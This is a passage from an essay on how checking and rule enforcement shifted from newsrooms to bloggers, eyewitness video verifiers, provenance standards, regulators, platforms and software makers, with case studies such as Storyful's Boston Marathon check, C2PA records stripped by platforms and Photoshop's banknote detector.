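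Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who wrote the blog Instapundit, told The Christian Science Monitor that "the check on blogs is other blogs". He said a blogger with a reputation for getting facts wrong would soon hear about it. Dorf on Law's *Bloggers' Codes and Blogs as "First Amendment Institutions"* (2007) similarly argues that blogs might collectively do much of the verification and correction that newspapers did in-house.

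In 2003 Sean-Paul Kelley, whose blog The Agonist covered the war in Iraq, copied material from a private intelligence firm's newsletter without credit. Other bloggers exposed him. But most who responded did not criticise him, according to the symposium panel, and some said that copying was simply part of blogging. Kelley said he wasn't really a journalist, although at other times he had said he was. He was still publishing a year later, whereas Jayson Blair, a reporter who had plagiarised and invented stories for the *New York Times*, lost his job in 2003.

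Bloggers also chose whom to check, while a copy editor read every story that came to the desk, whichever party it helped. The people who disputed the CBS memos were mostly conservatives who wanted the story to be false, and a conservative public relations firm boasted of supplying reporters with quotes from document experts. Their motives do not make them wrong about the memos, but errors that no rival has a reason to look for may stay online, and there is no count of how many did.

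Bloggers who made a living from their sites had more to lose. Aarons-Mele (2008), in *Bloggers*, interviewed 10 well-known paid bloggers, who all said that following an ethical code was crucial, though each had written their own. One said her subscriber numbers fell whenever she slacked off. Readers can punish a blogger this way more reliably for being dull or late than for being wrong, because they notice dull or late posts at once but may never find out about errors.

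### Creators since blogging

Most people who would once have started a blog now post videos and short messages on platforms run by large companies. In 2024 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published *Behind the Screens*, a survey of 500 content creators in 45 countries, each with at least 1,000 followers. It found that 62% did not systematically check information before sharing it, and 42% said they judged a source's credibility mainly by the number of likes and shares.

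In 2006, 35% of American bloggers told Pew that they often took extra time to verify facts, so in both surveys only a little over a third of people described checking as a regular habit. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the questions and populations differed, and UNESCO's 500 creators are too few and too varied to represent millions. Either way, there is little sign that checking became normal as amateur publishing matured. Likes are also a poor substitute for Rosen's linking norm, because a like shows only that someone enjoyed the post, while a link lets readers check whether the source supports the claim.

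About three-quarters of the creators told UNESCO they would like training, so many may skip checks because they don't know how to do them, and a course could teach them. Breed's reporters had no courses either, but they had older colleagues to learn from, while most creators work alone.

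## Smartphone video: checking moves from the person filming to the newsroom

Bloggers set out to publish something, but many people who film news on a phone happen to be standing nearby. Newsrooms call their footage user-generated content, though "eyewitness video" is a more exact name for what a bystander shoots. A news crew notes the time, the place and the names of the people on screen, considers whether to show a dying person's face, and sends its footage to an editor who can cut it. A bystander usually does none of this, so someone else has to do it after the video is public.

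### Minneapolis and Christchurch

On 25 May 2020, 17-year-old Darnella Frazier saw police officers pinning George Floyd to the ground outside a Minneapolis shop. She filmed for about 10 minutes while officer Derek Chauvin knelt on Floyd's neck. Poynter (2021) reported that the police department published a statement the next day headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". Frazier posted her video on Facebook hours after the killing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Darnella Frazier, who recorded the murder of George Floyd* (2021), and anyone who watched it could see that the headline was misleading.

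An editor in 1980 would have had the police statement and perhaps a phone call from a teenager who disputed it. Frazier's film helped to convict Chauvin of murder, and the Pulitzer board gave her a special citation that stressed how much reporters depend on ordinary people to uncover the truth (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Darnella Frazier*). She had no training in any professional code, but it is hard to think of a rule she broke. Her film was also easy to check, because police body cameras had recorded the same scene. A year later she described it as "a traumatic life-changing experience" (The 19th, 2021), and she had no employer to look after her.

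The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 killed 51 people and broadcast 17 minutes of video live on Facebook from a camera on his helmet. Training would have made no difference, because he was not a bystander and wanted people to see the film. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gives Facebook's account of what followed. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported it. Before anyone alerted the company, a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy. Over the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, so nearly 300,000 reached the site before they were removed.

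Television stations had the same footage and time to edit it. ACMA (2019), the Australian broadcasting regulator, reviewed more than 200 hours of coverage and found that no station had shown the full film or the moment a bullet hit anyone. Editors treated one scene, in which the gunman aims at two people in a doorway, in four different ways, from frozen images to a black screen. ACMA thought some of the coverage might have broken the industry's codes, but it made no formal findings, partly because the broadcasters had behaved responsibly. New Zealand's regulator, the BSA, upheld one complaint and ordered the pay-television company Sky to pay $4,000 in costs for relaying an Australian news channel that had repeatedly shown clips of the shooting, with subtitles for the gunman's commentary.

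The broadcasters' codes worked fairly well on television but did nothing to stop the Christchurch film from spreading online, where governments only later wrote removal rules for platforms. Most people who stream from their phones do no harm, but in Christchurch one man supplied the film and a small minority kept copying it. This is worst-case harm, which is determined by the single worst act rather than by average behaviour. A newsroom that checks footage carefully can avoid adding to this harm but cannot prevent it.

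### How Storyful checked a marathon video

With ordinary eyewitness video, newsrooms had to work out what a news crew would have told them. Malachy Browne helped develop a method for this at Storyful, a Dublin company that checks social media footage for news organisations. In *Verifying Video*, he tells journalists to assume that a video is a copy and that its description is false, then to collect several pieces of evidence, because no single one is enough.

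In *Verifying a Key Boston Bombing Video*, Browne applies the method to a clip from April 2013. A woman was filming her last mile of the Boston Marathon when the second of two bombs went off just ahead of her.

The first step was finding the original upload. The clip was on YouTube under an obscure username with no personal details. Every YouTube video has a unique code in its web address. Searching Twitter for the clip's code turned up an account with a similar username, whose owner described the clip as her mother's view of the explosion. A Pinterest account with the same username gave a real name, which led to the Facebook page of a teenager in a small town in New York State.

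Storyful used landmarks to establish where the video was filmed. A Boston journalist the company already trusted had posted a photograph of the blast, with location data that put it on Boylston Street. The buildings in the photograph and the video matched Google Street View, and some of the same runners appeared in both.

The time came from race records. The marathon's website listed one runner with the teenager's surname. She had passed the 40-kilometre mark at 2:38 p.m., averaging 10 minutes a mile, and never crossed the finish line. The bombs exploded at about 2:50. At that pace, she would have covered 1.2 of the remaining 1.36 miles in those 12 minutes, leaving her about 260 metres short of the finish, on the correct stretch of street.

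Storyful then found her number in a public directory and phoned her. She confirmed that the video was hers, that news organisations could use it, and that she had told the police about it. All of this took about 10 minutes.

Permission to use the video did not settle every question about safety. Although the video was posted under a pseudonym, Storyful had also learned the runner's age, home town, employer and uncle's name during its search, and anyone hostile to her could have found the same things. The other people on the street had not agreed to appear. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, asks journalists in its guidelines to consider everyone a clip could hurt, including the people on camera, the person who filmed, the person who uploaded and the audience. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *How to teach the ethics of using eyewitness video* explains the guidelines and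 mentions that the man who filmed Eric Garner's death during a police chokehold in New York later regretted attaching his name to the footage.

### Finding a date from shadows

Few events have a public minute-by-minute record of where everyone was. Browne considers the date the hardest thing to establish for an obscure video, and upload times can mislead. YouTube stamped videos in Pacific time, so clips of the August 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta, Syria, that people there uploaded early on the 21st were dated the 20th. Russia's foreign ministry cited the earlier date as a reason to think the attack was staged.

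Weather records can help to rule a date out. Shadows can narrow the range of possible dates, as the BBC found with a film that began circulating in July 2018, in which soldiers shoot two women and two children. Cameroon's government first dismissed it as "fake news", according to BBC News' *Cameroon*. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2018) describes how reporters matched a ridge in the background to a town near the Nigerian border. Satellite pictures showed that one building in the film had no walls until after November 2014, so the film was shot after that and before another building in it was demolished. A footpath in the film appeared in satellite pictures only between January and April, according to the BBC thread that El Plural quotes, so the film was most likely shot in early 2015. The soldiers' shadows narrowed this to between 20 March and 5 April.

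The last step works because the sun's path across the sky changes through the year. The length of a shadow gives the sun's height *h* above the horizon, since tan *h* is the person's height divided by the shadow's length. The shadow's direction gives the sun's compass bearing *A*, measured from north. If *φ* is the latitude, then

sin *δ* = sin *φ* sin *h* + cos *φ* cos *h* cos *A*

where *δ* is the sun's declination, its angle north or south of the equator, which depends only on the date. Suppose that at 11° north, roughly the latitude of the town, a man's shadow points due west and is 1.7 times as long as he is tall. The sun is then due east and about 30° up, and the formula gives a declination of about 5.6°. The sun reaches that in early April and again in early September. Shadows alone therefore leave two possible dates, and in this case the footpath ruled out September.

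A rough reading of the shadows can also be enough. Amnesty International's researchers were trying to locate where videos of a massacre near Mahibere Dego, in Ethiopia, were filmed. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) explains that the shadows were much longer than the people, which meant early morning or late afternoon. The later videos showed dusk, so it was afternoon. The researchers then knew which way the shadows pointed, and looked for cliffs that ran in the right direction.

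### What most newsrooms did

Specialists achieved these successes. *Amateur Footage* (2014), from Columbia University's Tow Center, examined how 38 newsrooms around the world used eyewitness video, drawing on 64 interviews. Only two had never used any. The 24-hour channels averaged 11 items a day, but Al Jazeera Arabic raised that average by using about 50, so the typical channel used well under 11.

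Most newsrooms got this footage from news agencies and did not check it again, because they thought they were paying the agencies to do that. One foreign editor told the Tow Center that rechecking a clip from the AP would mean rechecking every story the agency sent. Relying on an agency is reasonable if its checks are good, and some were. The AP verified the uploader separately from the events in the footage. Storyful marked each video's source, date and location as confirmed, corroborated or unconfirmed, and sent this information to clients. Reuters had its regional bureaus and London staff look at material, but had no formal procedure for social media content. A newsroom unaware of these differences could not know how far to trust a clip. Editors at the *Washington Post* had made the same kind of mistake with Janet Cooke's story.

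Some public broadcasters in Europe ran their own checks on agency footage, but elsewhere senior editors often relied on instinct. One senior editor told the Tow Center that verification was "always an afterthought" and that people groaned when it came up in meetings. Journalists commonly asked uploaders for permission to use a picture without asking whether they had taken it, though many accounts copy other people's footage.

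Audiences were told little about any of this. The Tow Center's researchers counted how often broadcasters labelled footage as from outside the newsroom and how often they credited the uploader. Brown (2015), in *A global study of eyewitness media in online newspaper sites*, then did the same for eight newspaper websites over three weeks in 2014, and found 4,971 items of eyewitness media in 27,802 articles.

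| Where the footage appeared | Labelled | Credited |
|---|---|---|
| On television | 26% | 16% |
| On broadcasters' websites | 70% | 37% |
| On newspaper websites | 78% | 49%, including embedded posts |

Newspapers look best here partly because of how Brown counted. He included embedded posts, which display the uploader's name automatically, while the earlier study left them out of its credit figure. *The Guardian* embedded 84% of its eyewitness items, while the other seven sites embedded 6% or less. *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* supplied three-quarters of all items, so the overall percentages mostly describe two British newspapers. The *New York Times*, which used much of its footage in edited videos like those on television, labelled only 51%. Unlabelled footage is harder to find, so the true labelling rates are probably lower. Brown puts the television labelling rate at 22% instead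 of 26%, which makes little difference to the comparison.

Some broadcasters told viewers that pictures "cannot be independently verified". The AP had stopped using the phrase because it could mean anything from no checks to hours of work that left one detail unconfirmed. Other editors kept it because they thought it was honest, or as protection in case the pictures proved false.

Senior managers were mistaken about how their own newsrooms handled footage. At the start of the study, 10 of them gave answers suggesting that their organisations always verified footage, asked permission and gave credit. The counts showed that credit was not always given, and the journalists who handled footage every day said the same about verification and permission. Campbell's interviews with picture editors had the same weakness.

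Checking this material can also harm the people who do it. A study by Anthony Feinstein and colleagues, summarised by the Tow Center, found that journalists who viewed eyewitness footage more frequently had more anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, and drank more heavily. A verifier may have to watch a killing frame by frame, whereas a news crew filming it would see it once.

### Codes for other people's footage

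The Online News Association, a professional body for digital journalists, drew up a Social Newsgathering Ethics Code with help from several organisations, including Eyewitness Media Hub, which Brown and two other researchers on the Tow Center study had founded. Two of the code's ten standards extend old rules by committing newsrooms to try to verify footage as carefully as anything else they publish, and to be open about how much they have verified. Most of the others concern people. Journalists should seek informed consent from whoever made the footage, explain where it will appear, and think about whether a credit could endanger that person. They should also consider whether asking for footage will encourage others to take risks. Two standards deal with journalists' own safety and mental health.

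The BBC, CNN, Agence France-Presse and *The Guardian* were among the founding supporters. Their support commits them to little, because most of the standards begin with words such as "endeavoring" or "considering", and supporters agree only that following them "would be desirable". Like the Society of Professional Journalists' code, the standards need an employer to enforce them. Two years after the standards appeared, Tubman (2018) interviewed seven specialists for *How Newsrooms Use User Generated Content* and concluded that practitioners still had no established rules for approaching eyewitnesses. She describes a student who posted from a hiding place during the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. Reporters sent the student interview requests while the gunman was still in the building.

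Investigators who want to use online video in court need stricter rules, because a defence lawyer can ask who has handled a file since it was downloaded. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the United Nations human rights office wrote the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations (2020) for this purpose. It divides the work into searching, a first assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Newsrooms tend to neglect preservation, although platforms delete videos and uploaders close accounts. An investigator following the protocol saves the web address, the page, the file and the time of capture, and computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Altering a single frame would change the hash, so a matching hash years later shows that nobody has changed the saved copy. Verification is a separate step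 because the hash cannot show that the video was genuine when the investigator found it.

The protocol has no penalties of its own, but judges can give little weight to carelessly collected evidence. This gives investigators a reason to follow it that a television producer on a deadline lacks. Neither document binds the person filming.

### Provenance records

Another approach is to have the device record what a camera crew would have written down. A provenance record is data attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was changed. The idea predates smartphones. In 1994 Fred Ritchin, a former picture editor of the *New York Times Magazine*, and colleagues at New York University proposed a small printed icon that would let readers tell unaltered photographs from altered ones. It never became standard, and it depended entirely on the publisher's honesty, since a magazine willing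 to alter a photograph could also leave it unmarked.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) runs the current standard, which reaches the public under the name Content Credentials. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021. It replaces the publisher's word with a digital signature:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it in a record with details such as the camera model and the time.
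2. The camera signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public certificate to check the signature, but cannot produce a new one.
3. If someone crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed record of the edit and keeps the first.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash. If anyone has changed the picture without recording it, the two hashes differ and the check fails.

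A valid signature shows which device or company made the record but, like a RAW file, can't show that a scene was staged. AI companies use the same standard to mark what their models generate. The bigger weakness is that anyone can delete the whole record. The Decoder found that videos saved with the download button in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the record, but videos saved by right-clicking did not. Most genuine photographs have no record either, so viewers can't tell from a missing record whether an image is genuine.

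Platforms delete records too. In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a record naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight large platforms. All eight stripped the record, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. This should not have surprised professional photo checkers, because First Draft's *True or False?* had already warned that nearly every social network removed Exif data, the time and camera settings that cameras store in a picture.

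Larger tests gave similar results to the test with one clip. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. All except Instagram had improved. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, part of the problem was technical. Meta marked its generated images with a different kind of data that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read, and Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's.

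TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). This is weak evidence that labelling will improve, because Meta, which owns Instagram, already had a seat when Instagram came last. In December 2026 Instagram put more of the responsibility for labelling on the people who post (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026), but those who post deceptive videos are the least likely to label them.

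Keeping every record could expose people who need anonymity, so platforms that strip records may be protecting some uploaders by accident. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary maker films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the footage might identify her even though she used no AI. WITNESS broadly supports rules on AI transparency but wants them to protect people like her.

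### Generated video in the news

Without reliable records, newsrooms have had to apply the older methods to video that may be AI-generated. Chatbots are little help in detecting fakes. The Decoder reported that in a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of fake videos from OpenAI's own Sora, and Grok wrongly authenticated one clip as coming from a fictional programme called "Sora News".

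Comparing footage from several cameras works better. On 24 January 2026 federal agents shot dead Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse, at a protest in Minneapolis. Greg Bovino, the Border Patrol commander, claimed that Pretti had wanted to "massacre law enforcement". Brenna Smith, who found and checked the footage for the Wall Street Journal, described the work in Storybench's *How an open-source investigation by the Wall Street Journal*. Her team searched for the first posting of each clip, matched locations, and lined up the videos to watch the same moment from several angles. A colleague used police radio traffic to establish the times. Lawyers and standards editors then reviewed the story, which compared each official claim with the footage. CBS News' *Visual investigation, witness accounts of deadly Minneapolis shooting* also verified videos from several angles and found them inconsistent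 with official statements.

A forger can generate one convincing clip in seconds, but would find it much harder to produce several that match one another, the street and the police radio, and then post them from believable accounts. Smith still wanted to talk to the first person to post each clip. That was difficult because every reporter was looking for the same few people, and those people had just watched a man die.

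Even the reference material needs checking. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake forest. The repeated trees revealed the edit, as repeated smoke had in Adnan Hajj's photograph of Beirut, and other companies' satellite pictures showed the buildings.

Much false footage requires no AI. In November 2026 people shared a video of red lights in the sky as evidence of a suspected drone incident at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) showed that the clip was older. Looking for the earliest upload, the first step in Browne's method, catches this kind of mistake no matter how realistic the footage is.

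Browne now works on visual investigations at the *New York Times*. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he predicts that verifying pictures and sound will become "extremely challenging". His team publishes its evidence and reasoning along with its conclusions, partly because viewers no longer know what to believe and partly because this prompts people with more information to get in touch. Video of an event that only one person filmed will be the hardest to defend. The BBC used a ridge, a footpath and shadows as evidence against Cameroon's denial. A forger with satellite pictures and a good enough video generator might eventually get all three right, and reporters would then depend more on finding the person who filmed the video.

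## Law, platforms and software makers take over enforcement

Newsrooms could check the footage they broadcast, but no newsroom checks a skin-cream review on Instagram. Outside newsrooms, regulators, platforms and software companies have taken over part of the editor's job. They have made some progress against hidden payments, retouched images of bodies and forged money, but much less against false claims.

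### Hidden payments

A newspaper could fire a reporter who took gifts from a company, but nobody could fire a blogger, and companies soon began sending bloggers free products and cash. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, revised its endorsement guides, which dated from 1980. Under the guides, people who recommend a product must disclose any "material connection" to the seller, such as a payment or a free sample, that consumers would not expect. According to the Benton Institute's *FTC Rules on Testimonial Advertisements, Bloggers, Celebrity Endorsements*, this principle was old and the agency added new examples of it.

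The guides interpret advertising law but are not law themselves. The FTC can bring cases against companies and individuals who break the underlying law, according to Mondaq's *FTC Revises Advertising Guidelines for Endorsements and Testimonials*. In practice it put pressure on the companies. Jones Day's *The Effects and Implications of the Revised FTC Guides in Advertising* (2010) reports that Mary Engle, an FTC official, said the agency did not intend to target bloggers. When someone at an advertising conference asked her what to do about a paid blogger who did not disclose the payment, she said the company should "fire" the blogger, according to FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Issues and Then Explains New Guidance* (2009). She added, to laughter from the audience, that the FTC would not sue "right away".

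Bloggers objected that newspaper reviewers had always received free books without telling readers. The FTC based its disclosure test on what readers would expect, and it assumed that newspaper readers knew publishers supplied the books. That was a reasonable assumption, but it exempted newspaper reviewers and not bloggers who received the same free books.

The FTC revised the guides again in 2023, adding more advice on online reviews. A separate rule, in effect since October 2024, bans fake reviews and, unlike the guides, carries fines. The law firm Keller and Heckman gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation, so a company that bought 100 fake reviews could in theory owe $5.3 million. But the agency took its first public action under the rule 14 months after it took effect, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for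 Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The rule mostly doesn't cover influencers who hide a payment for a genuine recommendation.

The best measurement of compliance comes from Europe, where consumer law also requires influencers to disclose advertising. The European Commission and authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers and published the results in February 2024. They found that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% always disclosed that it was advertising. The authorities planned to investigate more than 300 of the influencers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Influencers face probes after EU-wide sweep* (2024).

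The 20% is a share of influencers, and one who labelled nine paid posts out of ten would count as a failure, so the share of paid posts with a label may well have been higher. On the other hand, inspectors could recognise only the posts that looked commercial, so they would have missed paid posts that looked like sincere recommendations. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that 38% of the influencers did not use the disclosure labels that platforms provide, and that many wrote something vaguer, such as "collaboration" (16%) or "partnership" (15%). People who chose those words seem to have known that they owed readers an explanation, so ignorance is a poor excuse for many of the failures.

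### Retouched bodies

Fashion photographers never had the news photographers' rule against altering pictures, so Israel, France and Norway required altered pictures to be labeled instead of banning them.

| Country | Since | Whom the law binds | What triggers the label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2013 | Advertisers | Software made a model look thinner | No criminal penalty, but people can sue |
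| France | 2017 | Advertisers who use pictures of models | Software made a model's figure thinner or fuller | €37,500, or up to 30% of the cost of the advertising |
| Norway | 2022 | Advertisers and people they pay, including influencers | Any change to the shape, size or skin of a body | Fines set by the consumer authority |

Norway's rule is the strictest. According to the Norwegian Consumer Authority, removing a single pimple requires a label, as does narrowing a jaw, thickening hair or adding make-up digitally. The label must cover about 7% of the picture and stay on screen throughout a film, even when the retouched person is out of shot. If the authority suspects retouching, the advertiser must prove there was none, so the authority recommends keeping the original files. World Press Photo's contest also puts the burden of proof on photographers.

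Norwegian officials require a label if an advertiser retouches even one pimple, which avoids most of the argument over "excessive" changes that picture editors never settled. They still have to judge some changes of brightness and contrast case by case. Lipstick, flattering light and cosmetic treatment before the shoot need no label, so advertisers can still publish unlabelled pictures of bodies that almost nobody has.

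It is unclear how many advertisers obey. Norwegian authorities have traditionally let an offender take down an advertisement before issuing a fine, according to the legal guide publisher Chambers and Partners. CORQ's *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, a trade commentary on influencers, gave no count but had the impression that very little had changed. It suggested that influencers did not want an ugly label to distract from a brand's product.

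Psychologists have tested whether such labels help viewers, typically by showing young women fashion pictures with or without a label and then asking how satisfied they feel with their own bodies. Marika Tiggemann of Flinders University and her colleagues ran several of these experiments and mostly found that the label made no difference. In one, women who often compared themselves with others felt worse after seeing a label that named the altered body part, perhaps because it drew their attention to that part.

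These experiments lasted minutes and can't show whether labels discourage retouching, which is also one of Norway's aims. There is some evidence that labels do. When the French law took effect in 2017, Getty Images, a large picture agency, stopped accepting pictures in which a model's body shape had been retouched. The rule applied to photographers far outside France, and the agency could enforce it by refusing to sell their work.

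### Platforms

American platforms remove posts mostly because they choose to, a freedom that dates from two lawsuits over early online services. In 1991 a federal judge found that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was no more responsible for that content than a bookshop is for its books. In 1995 a New York judge held Prodigy responsible for a user's accusations against a brokerage firm because Prodigy did screen its message boards, which meant that a company was legally safer if it checked nothing.

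Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post and protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Users remain responsible for their own words. Congress hoped that platforms would moderate but did not require it. The European Union's later Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from what they host, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but it does not outlaw false statements as such.

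A platform's rules apply to everyone with an account. When another user complains about a post or software flags it, the platform reviews it and can label it, show it to fewer people, delete it or close the poster's account.

Platforms enforce their rules mostly with software. It can compare an upload with a list of banned files, as Facebook's did with the Christchurch film, or estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Suppose people post 100 million items a day, 100,000 of them break a particular rule, and the software catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90,000 posts that break the rule and 999,000 that don't. If each reviewer checked 500 posts a day, checking them all would take about 2,200 reviewers working every day, for that one rule. The platform could instead delete only the posts that the software scores as near-certain violations, but then more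 violations would stay up.

Meta chose the second course in January 2025. It said that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, and that it would reserve automatic removal for illegal and severe violations. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Since 2016 Meta had paid outside organisations, many of them newsrooms, to rate the accuracy of posts. It added warnings to posts rated false and showed them to fewer people. This was the closest social media came to a copy desk, although the fact-checkers worked after publication and could not delete anything. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the fact-checkers too politically biased. They replied that Meta had decided what happened to the posts.

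Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system borrowed from X, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp would always win, so X's formula looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It treats each rating, from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), as

rating ≈ *μ* + *u* + *n* + *v* × *w*

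where *μ* is the average of all ratings, *u* is how generous the rater is, *n* is how helpful the note is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's slant. The software estimates these numbers from the ratings themselves. As X first published the formula, a note generally appears if *n* reaches about 0.4.

In an example where the average rating is 0.3, all raters are of ordinary generosity (*u* = 0), and half have a viewpoint of +1 and half −1, a partisan note with *n* = 0.1 and a slant of 0.4 gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 from the +1 raters and 0 from the −1 raters. A note with *n* = 0.5 and no slant gets 0.8 from both groups. The +1 raters like the two notes equally, but only the second appears.

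Such a system is hard for one camp to take over, but it is slow, and most of the notes volunteers propose never appear. As on Slashdot, the ratings measure opinion rather than accuracy. A true note about a subject that divides people along the usual lines may never win support from both sides, and false claims often spread on those subjects.

Platforms' own compliance figures are hard to use. Meta publishes an estimate, based on samples, of "prevalence", the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. But Meta writes those rules, and in January 2025 it loosened the ones on hateful conduct. A looser rule reduces prevalence even if people post the same things.

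### Banknotes in Photoshop

Central banks got a rule against counterfeiting built into production tools after counterfeiters quickly adopted desktop equipment. *What's in Your Wallet* reports an estimate by Robert Schafrik, who chaired a US committee on banknote design, that the share of counterfeiters using digital tools rose from under 1% to more than 50% in less than ten years.

The G10 central bank governors authorised a countermeasure against banknote counterfeiting in May 2000, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*. A working group of central banks then produced a detector that stops software and scanners from capturing or reproducing protected notes. The group offered the code to manufacturers for free, and Adobe added it to Photoshop CS in October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal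 Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004).

Adobe kept quiet about the anti-counterfeit measures at the banks' request. After a customer complained that the new $649 program behaved strangely with a picture of a $20 bill, Adobe admitted in January 2004 that it had added them (CRN, *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*). The rule applies to everyone who uses the program. If a file contains a protected banknote, the only penalty is that the picture will not open, and the system cannot track who tried to open it.

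The banks have not disclosed how the detector works. *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature* (McCullagh, 2004) reprinted a newspaper report that it looks for a pattern of five tiny circles, which designers had disguised as musical notes on the £20 note and as stars on the euro. This may describe colour copiers better than Photoshop, whose detector reportedly came from the digital watermarking company Digimarc and so may respond to a hidden mark instead.

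Foster (2004) passed on Adobe's explanation in *Cat's out of the bag*, an email from the Federal Reserve to other US officials. Kevin Connor, a product manager at Adobe, wrote that the company wanted to be a "good corporate citizen" and had tried to satisfy governments without disturbing normal use. He also compared counterfeit money to a hot potato, since whoever holds it last loses, and that could be an Adobe customer. Adobe gave up little by agreeing, because the code was free and few customers ever open a picture of a banknote.

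The banks could also threaten software makers with legislation. The newspaper European Voice (2004) reported that the EU's anti-fraud office had put "on ice" a law to force software makers to block banknotes, hoping that voluntary deals with Adobe, Jasc (the maker of Paint Shop Pro) and others would be enough. A European Central Bank (ECB) expert said a law was still possible if the deals failed. Later that year the ECB was still asking for compulsory rules, according to Business Recorder. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* describes adoption as voluntary.

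Such deals work only with a vendor that has something to lose. GIMP, a free image editor, did not adopt the detector. McCullagh pointed out that GIMP's users can change its code, so any of them could switch a detector off. Its developers might also not care what a foreign government wanted. GIMP's licence also obliges anyone who distributes the program to publish its source code, and the central banks want the detector's code kept secret.

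Commercial software also blocks images of banknotes inconsistently. In 2015 an editor ran an informal test for Hyperallergic's *What Happens When You Try to Photoshop Money*. Photoshop refused five images of banknotes, including two Canadian $5 bills on which people had drawn Spock from *Star Trek*, and opened eight others, including a photograph of a $1 bill. This may not be a fault, since Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* promises only to block "detailed" images and some of the test pictures may have been too small. Apple's Preview did not block any images.

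Nobody has shown how many forgers the detector stops. Disruption Banking's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* reports that banks withdrew about 444,000 fake euro notes in 2025. They had withdrawn 307,000 in the first half of 2004 alone, when far fewer genuine notes were in circulation. The European Central Bank (ECB) has since redesigned its notes and police have closed print shops, so the detector may account for little of the decline. The ECB (2025) still supports the system.

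In 2004, customers called Photoshop's currency detector censorship and worried that the program would block copyrighted or adult pictures next. Photoshop still opens both. The complaint that the detector blocks lawful uses has held up better. In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, Ripps (2025) asked Adobe how merely opening such a picture could be illegal. A community manager had already told him that central banks had requested the feature, but that did not answer his question.

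### Why some rules became law

| Rule | What an official has to establish | Who answers for a breach | Who pressed for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose payment | Whether money or goods changed hands | The company that paid, and the endorser | Consumer agencies |
| Label retouched bodies | Whether the picture differs from the original file | The advertiser | Campaigners against eating disorders |
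| Do not copy banknotes | Whether the picture shows a banknote | The counterfeiter | Central banks |
| Check a claim before publishing it | Whether the author tried hard enough to find out | The author, often anonymous | Scattered readers, and people the claim has hurt |

Copyright fits the pattern of the first three rules. Film studios and record companies organised early, infringement is usually easy to identify, and under a 1998 law a platform that ignores a proper notice from the owner can become liable for the copy. In 2025 Congress added a rule on sexual images posted without consent. People harmed by a careless story, by contrast, seldom know one another, and each would have to argue about different facts.

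A clear test also doesn't guarantee compliance, because the evidence may be unavailable to the enforcer. An inspector looking at an Instagram post cannot see the influencer's bank account, whereas Photoshop's detector needs only the picture. So a rule backed by fines can leave four in five influencers short of full disclosure, while a detector with no fines works well in the programs that include it. A forger can still use another program.

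Critics object on free-speech grounds that these rules either force people to say something or stop them from using a picture, and that officials who can require labels on pictures may later require them on opinions. Defenders reply that the rules concern selling. Since 1985 the US Supreme Court has allowed governments to require plain factual disclosures from advertisers, reasoning that customers gain more from the information than the advertiser loses by disclosing it. I find that convincing for a paid post, but less so for a label that covers 7% of the picture, which an advertiser may reasonably see as a punishment.

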